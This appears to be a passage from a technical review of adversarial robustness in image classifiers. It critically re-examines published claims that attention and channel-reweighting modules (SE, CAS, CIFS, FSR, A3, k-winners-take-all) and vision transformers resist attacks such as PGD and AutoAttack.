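Adding attention alone raised accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD-200 but only 0.3 under CW-100. PGD-200 was the stronger attack on the plain network and CW-100 was stronger on the network with attention, so neither figure compares the two networks under their strongest attacks. Taking the lower accuracy for each network gives 38.64% without attention and 40.31% with it, a gain of 1.7 points. The same calculation gives a gain of 1.7 points for a network three times as wide and 0.7 for the narrow network on CIFAR-100.

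The regulariser contributed more than attention. On the narrow CIFAR-10 network, the regulariser alone gained 4.2 points, and adding attention gained another 1.4. The further gain from attention was only 0.4 points on the wide network and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. No repeated runs were reported, so these last two differences could easily be due to chance.

The wide networks were less robust than the narrow ones, which Liu and JaJa attribute to overfitting during adversarial training. They suggest stopping training earlier, so part of attention's gain might disappear if they compared each network at its best point in training. The module also replaced average pooling with a convolution between two max-pooling layers, and no control network had this change without attention.

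As evidence for the mechanism, Liu and JaJa show that the module gives larger weights to features that change less under attack. However, the weights apply to positions, so when a position on the object holds both robust and non-robust features, the module has to keep or suppress them together.

### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

If self-attention made networks robust, networks built almost entirely from it should have a clear advantage. A vision transformer (ViT), for example, cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the vectors with repeated layers of self-attention. Several early studies found networks based on self-attention harder to attack than convolutional ones. *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition* (2020) replaced the convolutions of a ResNet with self-attention and reached this conclusion partly from short attacks.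 A four-step attack still left ResNet-50 with 11.8% accuracy, so a longer attack might have narrowed the difference.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on published networks with standard training. The best transformer kept 59.8% accuracy, compared with at most 16.7% for the convolutional networks. The researchers attribute the difference to fine, high-frequency patterns, which convolutional networks learn more readily and attackers can easily change. The networks differed in size and training, and the original ViTs were pretrained on a dataset of 14 million images. Shao and colleagues chose separately tuned networks because a single training recipe could favour one type.

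Their hybrids are more direct evidence about adding attention to convolution. Feeding a ResNet's features into a ViT made it more accurate but less robust than a plain ViT. Another hybrid's robust accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.8% with ten more transformer layers, but the larger network also had wider layers and almost three times as many parameters (64 million against 22 million), so the extra attention may not have caused the gain. By contrast, *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that hybrids were more robust than both plain ViTs and ResNets under an attack that averaged gradients over random transformations.

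Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, matching ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size (22 million) and almost identical ImageNet accuracy after standard training. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 17.8%. At 4/255, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

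They then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Activation | No attack | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

DeiT-S's accuracy under AutoAttack was nine points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Giving ResNet-50 GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, removed the entire difference. Without this control, researchers would have wrongly attributed the difference to self-attention.

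Bai and colleagues still used different training recipes for the two networks, because ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and DeiT-S lost more than eight points of accuracy under PGD-100 with the convolutional recipe. Giving each network settings that suit it is fairer than using one recipe for both, but it leaves some differences uncontrolled.

Differences in training also explained DeiT-S's apparent advantage over ResNet-50 against visible patches covering up to 10% of the image. After standard training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of the image-mixing and distortion methods used for DeiT-S raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

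Self-attention did seem to help with unusual but unattacked images, such as objects in odd settings. Bai and colleagues fed ResNet-18 features into a small transformer, and this hybrid handled such images better than ResNet-50. They did not attack the hybrid, so the result does not show that attention makes a convolutional network more adversarially robust.

Researchers continued to disagree after this comparison. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes two groups of studies, one finding transformers more robust than convolutional networks and the other finding the two similarly vulnerable. A 2026 review, *In Transformer We Trust?*, says that early claims were often based on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*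 (2026) adds that such comparisons measure performance without analysing what attention does during adversarial training.

Transfer attacks can also make comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks misleading. Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial examples do not readily transfer between the two. A transformer that withstands perturbations computed on a ResNet may therefore be no harder to attack directly than the ResNet.

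By 2026, the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet networks included both transformers and convolutional networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected four high-performing networks trained with perturbations of up to 4/255: two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L) and two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L). ConvNeXt has no self-attention, but it borrows other features from transformers, such as larger filters and a patch-based first layer. Shao and colleagues found that borrowing such features narrows the robustness gap. The leading networks also differ in size and training, so Swin-L's first place on RobustBench does not show that adding self-attention to ConvNeXt would make it more robust.

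## Channel-reweighting modules built as defences

The modules CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 were designed to improve robustness, unlike SE and CBAM. Each sits near the end of an adversarially trained network and is trained with extra loss terms. The original papers report gains under PGD for all four. In the one comparison that tests all four with AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS reduce robustness, FSR improves it slightly on average, and A3 improves it by two to three points.

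### Suppressing channels that attacks activate

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared the channels that ordinary and attacked images activate. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the last feature map of a ResNet-18 and counted a channel as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest average. After standard training, attacked images produced larger activations than ordinary images, spread more evenly across channels, so they often activated channels that ordinary images of the same class seldom did. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in size, but attacks still activated about 150 of these seldom-active channels.

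Their module, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), contains a small classifier of its own. This classifier has a weight $M_{c,k}$ for each class $c$ and channel $k$, and scores the classes from the channel averages $z_k$. The module then multiplies every channel $u_k$ by its weight for a single class $\hat{y}$:

$$\tilde{u}_k = M_{\hat{y},k}\,u_k, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_k M_{c,k}\,z_k$$

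During training, the module uses the correct class in place of $\hat{y}$. At test time it has to rely on the small classifier's prediction.

Suppose there are three channels, with weights of 1.2, 0.1 and 0.6 for "cat" and 0.1, 1.2 and 0.6 for "dog". A photograph of a cat gives channel averages of 2, 1 and 1, so "cat" scores 3.1 and "dog" 2.0. The module therefore applies the "cat" weights, which amplify the first channel slightly and almost remove the second. If an attacker shifts the averages to 1.4, 1.7 and 1, "dog" wins by 2.78 to 2.45. The module then switches to the "dog" weights, which almost remove the first channel and amplify the second, reinforcing the attack. This switch is abrupt, and the gradient of the network's final loss contains no information about when $\hat{y}$ will change, which is a possible source of gradient masking.

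The table gives results, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gradient attacks maximised the combined loss of the network and the module. Bai, Zeng and colleagues ran NAttack, a query-based attack, on 1,000 images with up to 20,000 queries each.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner loss | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 | 45.05 |
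| With CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 | 83.32 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 | 49.25 |
| With CAS | 85.83 | 65.21 | 55.99 | 67.17 | 79.42 |
| MART | 82.16 | 63.91 | 52.67 | 49.44 | 49.05 |
| With CAS | 86.95 | 63.64 | 54.37 | 63.16 | 81.93 |

The largest gains in this table are the least credible. With TRADES, CAS raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss by 16 points and under NAttack by 30. But PGD-20 reduced the same network's accuracy to 55.99%, so its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, and the other two attacks failed to find perturbations that exist. The many-step Carlini–Wagner attack did less damage than a single FGSM step. Bai, Zeng and colleagues explain that CAS separates the classes more widely, which makes attacks on the margin harder. This may well hinder those two attacks, but PGD still found perturbations that fooled the network.

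That leaves gains of about two to three points under PGD-20. In an ablation, these gains depended on the reweighting. The plain network's accuracy under this attack was 46.50%. Adding the small classifier and its loss without reweighting lowered it to 44.20%, while adding all three raised it to 48.88%. The reweighting step also contains the abrupt switch, so the ablation does not show whether the gains come from real protection or a less effective attack.

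### Weighting channels by relevance

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied which channels attacks activate, rather than how many. They defined a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of that class's score with respect to the channel's activation. In the last feature map of a ResNet, this is the channel's weight in the final layer. Even after adversarial training, attacked images strongly activated many channels with negative relevance to the correct class, which lowered that class's score. How well activation matched relevance also varied between classes. The largest activations were in the most relevant channels for "automobile", which had 69.0% accuracy under PGD-20, but not for "cat", which had 16.7%.

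Their module, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), computes the relevance afresh for each image. A small "probe" network makes a provisional prediction from the feature map. The module takes the two highest-scoring classes, adds their scores, and computes the gradient $g_k$ of this sum with respect to a uniform shift of channel $k$. A softmax turns the gradients into positive multipliers:

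$$m_k = \frac{\exp(g_k)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j)}$$

CIFS gives large multipliers to channels that raise the two highest class scores and small ones to channels that lower them. Yan and colleagues put it in the last two residual blocks, with a linear probe in the last and a two-layer probe in the one before.

If the linear probe works on channel averages, as the network's own final layer does, a uniform shift of channel $k$ changes the score of class $a$ by the weight $w_{a,k}$ times the shift. The relevance is then $g_k = w_{a,k} + w_{b,k}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two leading classes. The multipliers in that block therefore depend on the image only through which two classes lead. Like those of CAS, they change abruptly when a different class enters the top two, but they stay the same if the two leading classes trade places. An attacker therefore has to push the correct class out of the top two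 to turn the mask against it.

Pushing the correct class out of the top two is harder for an attack than pushing it out of first place. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20, the correct class came first for 46.62% of images and was among the top two for 71.71%. When CIFS used only the top class, its accuracy was 47.24%, almost no better than the plain network's. Accuracy rose to 51.23% with two classes but fell to 49.91% with three, perhaps because a third class brings in too many irrelevant channels.

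Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose how much weight to give the probes' predictions and the network's final prediction, and reported the worst result for each attack. In this test CAS lost its advantage, with 45.29% accuracy under PGD-20 compared with 46.62% for the plain network. CIFS kept its lead, but only when each network was trained to the end. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100 at the last pass through the training data and at each network's best point.

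| Network | Plain, last | CIFS, last | Plain, best | CIFS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.72 | 48.70 | 49.47 | 49.76 |
| WRN-28-10 | 47.08 | 51.51 | 54.17 | 52.03 |

The four-point gain at the end of training shrinks to 0.3 points for ResNet-18 at the best point in training, and becomes a loss of 2.1 points for the wide network. Most of the benefit of CIFS therefore came from slowing robust overfitting. Yan and colleagues present this as an advantage, and argue that comparing networks at the end of training is reasonable because they overfit. But a developer who wants a robust network can stop training the plain one early, which produced the most robust wide network in these experiments. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS did worse on the wide network because suppressing channels reduces its capacity.

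The AutoAttack test of CIFS used only APGD and Square Attack, and ran them against the final networks on 2,000 images. CIFS raised accuracy from 44.00% to 46.20% for ResNet-18 and from 47.20% to 49.75% for WRN-28-10. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so gains of this size are moderate evidence that CIFS improves robustness, and part of each gain may come from reduced overfitting.

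The gain also depended on the training method. With friendly adversarial training, a variant that uses gradually stronger attacks, CIFS raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-100 from 45.35% to 49.52%. With TRADES, it lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. TRADES alone slightly outperformed CIFS with ordinary adversarial training.

### Repairing features instead of removing them

Ilyas and colleagues found that non-robust features help to predict the label. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) built on this finding in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* and tried to repair such features. Their module, FSR, handles each value of the feature map separately rather than whole channels.

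A small convolutional network gives each value a robustness score $r$, and a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 divides the feature map $f$ into a robust part, $m \odot f$, and a non-robust part, $f^- = (1-m) \odot f$. A second small network, $R$, computes a correction from the non-robust part. The module applies the correction only where the mask is low, and adds everything together again. Because the two parts sum to $f$, the output simplifies to

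$$\tilde{f} = f + (1-m) \odot R(f^-)$$

FSR is thus a gated residual branch that adds a learned correction to the values it classifies as non-robust. It suppresses a value only if $R$ learns to output roughly the negative of that value. SE's gates, by contrast, can only scale existing values. FSR also needs more parameters than SE, adding 1.26 million to ResNet-18's 11.17 million.

Two loss terms determine what each part encodes. The first trains a small auxiliary classifier to predict the correct class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part, so the mask learns to separate the values that support the correct class from those responsible for the error. The second requires the same classifier to predict the correct class from the repaired part.

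A mask of exact zeros and ones would block gradients, so Kim, Cho and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth and noisy approximation. It looks complicated but reduces to a sigmoid:

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. At test time FSR gives both draws the same fixed value, so they cancel and the mask becomes $\sigma(10r)$. A score of 0.1 gives a mask of 0.73, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.993. The network is therefore deterministic, and the attacker can compute gradients through the mask, although they become very small where the sigmoid saturates.

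Kim, Cho and colleagues tested FSR against FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and an attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss. They report improvements of up to 8.57%, a figure that comes from VGG16 trained with TRADES on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and attacked with PGD-20. The gains were much smaller in other settings. Their *Supplementary Materials* (2023) give the share of CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-18 classified correctly under all four attacks. FSR raised it from 22.46% to 22.95% with adversarial training, from 23.45% to 24.40% with TRADES, and from 24.42% to 24.98% with MART. With TRADES, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 61.87% to 57.27%, a loss of 4.6 points for a robustness gain of less than one point.

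*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) also proposes scaling each activation separately, and criticises earlier modules for applying one factor to an entire channel.

### Scaling with a learned mask

A3 again operates on whole channels. Gonçalves and colleagues took the idea from research showing that rescaling a network's activations makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. They reasoned that attacked images are a kind of unfamiliar image.

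The module multiplies the channel averages by a learned matrix to get one score per channel, and turns the scores into a mask $m$ with the same Gumbel-softmax as FSR. It then adds up the absolute activations of all channels ($s_1$) and of the masked channels alone ($s_2$), and computes

$$f_m = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

At test time, A3 multiplies a channel by $1 - f_m$ if its mask is 1 and by $f_m$ if its mask is 0. If the total activation is 1,000 and the masked channels account for 100 of it, $f_m$ is about 0.67, so masked channels keep about a third of their size and the others keep about two thirds. The module therefore shrinks every channel. In ResNet-18, the matrix has 512 × 512 entries, or about 0.26 million parameters.

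During training, A3 uses an amplified copy of the features, with multipliers of $1 + f_m$ and $2 - f_m$. It also adds two loss terms. The first, the ranking loss, applies when the cross-entropy on the attacked image with shrunken features exceeds the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image with amplified features. The network can reduce this loss by classifying attacked images better with shrunken features or by classifying unperturbed images worse with amplified features. The second, the contrastive loss, pulls the scores for the attacked image towards those for the unperturbed image and away from those that the amplified features produce.

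With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under PGD-20 and from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Its PGD gain was by far the largest of the four modules on this network.

### The four modules in one comparison

Gonçalves and colleagues also trained the older modules, using each module's official code and recommended settings. They covered all 18 combinations of two networks (ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10), three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet) and three training methods (adversarial training, TRADES and MART). The first three columns of figures show the change in percentage points from the plain network for adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The next two show the average change over all 18 combinations.

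| Module | No attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | PGD-20, average | AutoAttack, average | Above baseline under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | −2.59 | +0.90 | −0.88 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 0 of 18 |
| CIFS | −4.42 | +2.18 | −0.63 | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0 of 18 |
| FSR | −2.26 | +2.33 | +1.64 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 14 of 18 |
| A3 | −0.67 | +9.54 | +3.00 | +4.2 | +2.3 | 18 of 18 |

CAS and CIFS both set channel weights from an internal prediction. On ResNet-18, they appear to improve robustness when tested with PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reverses this result. Under AutoAttack, both modules lowered accuracy in every combination tested, by about a point on average. Seed variation could explain one such loss, but is unlikely to explain all 18.

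FSR's results are too close to zero to show clearly whether it helps. It beat the plain network in most combinations, but lost 1.42 points with adversarial training and 1.80 with MART when added to the wide network on CIFAR-100. Its gains on ResNet-18 were also smaller than its designers, Kim, Cho and colleagues, had found. On CIFAR-100 under PGD-20, they measured gains of 0.94, 1.33 and 0.50 points for the three training methods, whereas Gonçalves and colleagues measured changes of +0.07, +0.13 and −0.40.

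These differences are a reason for some caution about the comparison, since the researchers who ran it had designed one of the methods compared. The results for CAS differ the most. It raised accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by 2.5 points in its original paper and by 2.2 in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, but lowered it by 2.6 in this comparison. Measuring this accuracy involves no attack, so the training must have differed. One known difference is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The papers that introduced CAS and CIFS used 0.0002 for ResNet-18, and Gonçalves and colleagues list 0.0005 for all their models. Even so, two groups that did not design CAS found it less robust than the plain network.

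Gonçalves and colleagues say that A3 achieves the highest AutoAttack accuracy with all three training methods, but their results contain two exceptions, both for the wide network on Tiny ImageNet. EMFF, a module that estimates how uncertain each feature is, scored 19.99% with TRADES, compared with 19.07% for A3, and 21.35% with MART, compared with 20.69% for A3.

### Switching A3 off

A3's gain of 9.54 percentage points under PGD-20 falls to 3.00 under AutoAttack. A test by Gonçalves and colleagues helps explain the difference. They took the ResNet-18 trained with A3, replaced the module with a function that returns its input unchanged, and attacked the network again. This network has the same architecture as the plain ResNet-18, so any remaining advantage must come from the training.

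| Attack | Plain network | Trained with A3, module off | Trained with A3, module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 85.11 | 84.37 |
| FGSM | 56.96 | 57.78 | 62.43 |
| PGD-20 | 49.12 | 51.56 | 58.66 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51 | 48.87 | 57.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 48.19 | 51.62 | 52.33 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 46.72 | 47.28 |

Under AutoAttack, the network with its module off was still 2.44 points more accurate than the plain one, about four fifths of the total gain of 3.00 points. Under PGD-20, the trained weights accounted for 2.44 of the 9.54 points gained and the active module for the other 7.10. Accuracy was 4.84 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 for both the plain network and the network with its module off, but 11.38 points lower with the module on. The active module therefore made PGD much less effective but the network only slightly more robust.

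When Gonçalves and colleagues set all the masked channels to zero, accuracy without an attack was 85.04%, compared with 85.11% with the module off, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.55%, compared with 46.72%. The masked channels therefore seem to matter little to the network's decisions. The module shrinks all the other channels by the same factor, $f_m$, and in ResNet-18 only average pooling and a linear layer come after it. At test time, then, A3 roughly multiplies all the class scores by a single number between 0 and 1.

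Such scaling does not change which class wins, but it does change the cross-entropy loss that PGD tries to increase. If three classes have scores of 3, 1 and 0 and the first is correct, the loss is 0.17. Halving all the scores raises it to 0.46, although the prediction is just as correct as before. Since $f_m$ depends on the image, PGD can raise the loss by making $f_m$ smaller instead of by changing the prediction. For scores $z_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and correct class $y$, the loss changes with $f_m$ at the rate

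$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_m} = \sum_i p_i\,(z_i - z_y)$$

This is negative whenever the correct class has the highest score, so reducing $f_m$ increases the loss. It stays negative even when a second class has an equal score, because the remaining classes still have lower scores. The Carlini–Wagner loss depends only on the two highest scores, so the increase in loss from shrinking them falls to zero as they become equal. The DLR loss in AutoAttack does not depend on the scale of the scores.

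The measurements fit this account. With A3 on, 30 steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss did 4.7 points more damage than 100 steps on cross-entropy, whereas on the plain network they did slightly less. The module also lowered the network's average confidence in its correct predictions on unperturbed images from 84.35% to 71.49%, as shrinking the scores would. Direct evidence would come from the values of $f_m$ in this network under attack, which nobody has published.

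Gonçalves and colleagues also tested several variations on the design, which show the same pattern.

| Version of A3 on ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 58.66 | 47.28 |
| Module off at test time | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Mask of exact zeros and ones | 52.23 | 46.83 |
| $f_m = s_2/s_1$, without logarithms | 51.95 | 46.85 |
| Placed after the first block | 52.12 | 47.02 |
| Ranking loss replaced by extra cross-entropy on attacked images | 53.50 | 46.73 |
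| No ranking loss | 51.41 | 45.41 |

Five of these changes lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points under PGD-20, but only by about half a point or less under AutoAttack. The logarithms, the smooth mask and the position near the end of the network therefore appear to improve accuracy under PGD but hardly affect it under AutoAttack. Removing the ranking loss without replacing it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.87 points, and removing the contrastive loss lowered it by 0.58. A plain term that gives more weight to attacked images recovered most of what the ranking loss contributed. Much of A3's real benefit may therefore come from a change in the training loss, as in TRADES and MART, rather than from reweighting channels.

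Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the network's advantage, which remains when the extra parameters are switched off. But no tested version removed both loss terms at once, so the experiments do not show how the module would perform with ordinary adversarial training alone.

In other settings, A3 also kept a larger share of its apparent gain under AutoAttack. Averaged over the 18 combinations, it gained 4.2 points under PGD-20 and 2.3 under AutoAttack. For ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on Tiny ImageNet, the AutoAttack gain (2.93 points) was larger than the PGD-20 gain. The switched-off test covers only one of the 18 combinations, so the trained weights might contribute less elsewhere.

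### Activations as evidence

The papers disagree on what robust activations should look like. Bai, Zeng and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues, hold that a network is more robust when its activations on attacked images are closer to those on ordinary images. Gonçalves and colleagues found that A3 makes the two sets of activations easier to tell apart. In the network trained with A3, attacked images produced a separate group of weak activations, which the module then pushed close to zero. Gonçalves and colleagues take this separation as a sign that A3 suppresses the effects of the attack.

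Neither pattern is good evidence of robustness unless the network is also tested with a strong attack. CAS brought the two sets of activations closer together, but networks with CAS did worse under AutoAttack. The separation in A3's network was already visible before the module rescaled anything. Like the test with the module switched off, this suggests that most of the change is in the trained weights.

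### Noise, masking checks and baselines

A3's mask contains the same random draws as FSR's, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not state whether they fix them at test time. If the draws stay random, a channel with a score of 0.5 falls on the masked side in about 62% of cases, so each step of an attack works against a slightly different network. The standard version of AutoAttack, whose four parts the paper lists, does not average over this randomness.

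Randomness could account for much of A3's gain under PGD, but probably for little of its gain under AutoAttack. The version with a binary mask uses no random draws, and it still beat the plain network by 2.55 points under AutoAttack. A hard threshold can also obstruct gradients, but AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use them.

Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways, following Athalye and colleagues. Accuracy fell as they increased PGD from 1 to 200 steps and as they raised the budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. A network without masking would produce all three results, but so could a network that makes PGD optimise the wrong objective. More steps and larger budgets still strengthen such an attack, but by less than they should. The large gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack is more informative.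 Popovic and colleagues had already warned against treating passing a checklist of tests as proof. None of the checks is an adaptive attack designed for A3.

The paper reports one result for each setting and does not report how much results vary between seeds. If A3's networks vary about as much as those of Huang and colleagues, chance would not explain a gain of 3.00 points, or gains in all 18 combinations, but it could explain most of the half-point differences between versions of the design.

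The choice of checkpoint matters more, because CIFS lost nearly all its advantage when Yan and colleagues compared networks at their best checkpoints. Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, reducing the learning rate after epochs 75 and 90, and do not say whether they evaluated the last checkpoint or the best one. Their plain ResNet-18 had 49.12% accuracy under PGD-20. This does not show which checkpoint they used, because the plain ResNet-18 of Yan and colleagues had 46.62% at the end of training and 50.64% at its best.

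The baseline for the wide network looks weak. Under PGD-100, the plain WideResNet-34-10 of Gonçalves and colleagues had 49.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and A3 raised it to 56.72%. Yan and colleagues got 54.17% from a smaller plain network, WRN-28-10, at its best point in training. The training settings differed, and choosing the best point on test images inflates the figure somewhat. But if early stopping alone can account for four of A3's seven points under PGD, it might also account for part of the 3.44 points that A3 gained on WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack. Testing this would require choosing each network's stopping point on separate validation images, then running AutoAttack on the plain network, the network with A3, and the same network with its module off.

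## Attacks adapted to the module

AutoAttack's fixed settings can fail if a module's gates switch abruptly, depend on random draws, or change the scale of the class scores without changing their order. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but its 5,000 queries per image give only limited protection against such failures. An evaluator builds an adaptive attack by changing the parts of the standard attack that do not suit the module.

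### What an evaluator changes

The attack's gradients have to pass through the gate. Automatic differentiation handles this for an SE block made of ordinary layers. But if the code detaches the gate from the gradient calculation, the attack treats the gate as a constant and can greatly underestimate the network's sensitivity, as in the earlier 8 × 8 example.

If the module makes a hard selection, the evaluator replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. CAS, for instance, applies the channel weights $M_{c,k}$ of whichever class $c$ its small internal classifier ranks first. A stand-in could mix the weights of all the classes according to their probabilities:

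$$\tilde{M}_k = \sum_c p_c\,M_{c,k}, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(a_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/T)}$$

Here $a_c$ is the internal classifier's score for class $c$, and the temperature $T$ sets how sharp the mixture is. In the earlier example, "cat" scored 3.1 and "dog" 2.0. With $T = 1$, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first channel's weight is about 0.93 instead of 1.2, and the second's is about 0.38 instead of 0.1. These weights now change gradually as the attacker shifts the channel averages, so the gradient indicates how to cause the switch. The evaluator still judges success on the original module. A very low temperature would approximate that module more closely, but at $T = 0.1$ the probability of "cat" is 0.99998 and the useful gradient has almost vanished.

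An evaluator attacking a random module averages gradients over many draws, but this doesn't help if the attack has the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that adds noise to each image and rejects the image if its class scores change too much. The defence's designers had already tried PGD with averaged gradients, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues instead moved each attacked image's logits towards those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and a detector that used a single source of noise caught only 17% of the attacked images. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

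Some modules have outputs of their own, which the evaluator can add to the attack's loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{module}}$$

For CAS or CIFS, the extra term pushes the internal classifier towards the wrong class, so that the module selects harmful weights. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack may fool the internal classifier without fooling the network, so the evaluator has to try several values of $\lambda$.

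The last change is to compute perturbations on a copy of the network without the gate, then apply them to the full network. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works well only if the two networks are nearly identical. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they started from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. If the module can be switched off after training, doing so gives a much closer copy than training a separate network.

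### k-winners-take-all

The clearest example of what adaptation can achieve is a defence that selects features by rank. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced a network's ReLU activations with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

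The competition runs across all channels and positions of the layer. The function keeps a fraction of the values equal to the sparsity ratio $\gamma$.

Suppose a layer holds the values 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and $k = 2$. The function keeps 0.90 and 0.50 and sets the other two to zero. If the next layer subtracts the third value from the second, its output is 0.50. Raising the third value by 0.02 puts it ahead of the second, and the output drops to −0.51. Before the change, the gradient with respect to the third value was zero because that value was switched off. Xiao and colleagues wanted such jumps in order to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them. They proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input very probably alter the set of winners.

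They tested the defence with several white-box attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table compares the lowest accuracy they measured for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 with the accuracy Tramèr and colleagues measured using an adaptive attack at the nearly identical budget of 8/255. Accuracies are percentages.

| Training | Activation | No attack | Lowest in original tests | Adaptive attack |
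|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Standard | k-winners-take-all, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | – |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran an otherwise ordinary PGD attack for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without reliably rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then measured the classification margin along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The margin stayed roughly constant between jumps, so the gradient at any point described only a tiny region around it.

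The final attack by Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider region. Each of its 100 steps used 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation equal to the whole budget, for a total of two million evaluations per image, 400 times as many as Square Attack makes. In the example, comparing the outputs when the third value is 0.46 and 0.52 gives a slope of about −17, which shows the attacker which way to move. Their printed formula averages gradients, which on its own would miss this jump. They may instead have estimated slopes from differences in the loss, since they had planned to do so and the formula divides by the size of the noise, as such an estimate would.

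The defence thus removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives. The masking had probably also weakened the attack used in training, as with thermometer encoding.

A common check for gradient masking, comparing transferred perturbations with white-box attacks, did not reveal the problem. Xiao and colleagues found that the transferred perturbations did less damage, even when they came from a separately trained copy of the network. PGD examples from a VGG-19 left the adversarially trained network with 73.4% accuracy. The researchers took these results as evidence that their defence did not have the usual weakness of masked gradients. But both kinds of attack were weak, so the comparison revealed little. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticises the transfer test, because the attacker in that test could neither query the defended network nor use the whole training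 set.

### Rank selection and sigmoid gates

Like channel attention, k-winners-take-all multiplies features by weights that depend on the image. But its weights are all 0 or 1, and an arbitrarily small change in the input can flip one. An SE gate changes smoothly. In the 8 × 8 example, shifting the channel average by 0.01 moves the gate by only about 0.01. Ordinary gradients describe this change accurately, so the failure of k-winners-take-all is not evidence that SE masks gradients.

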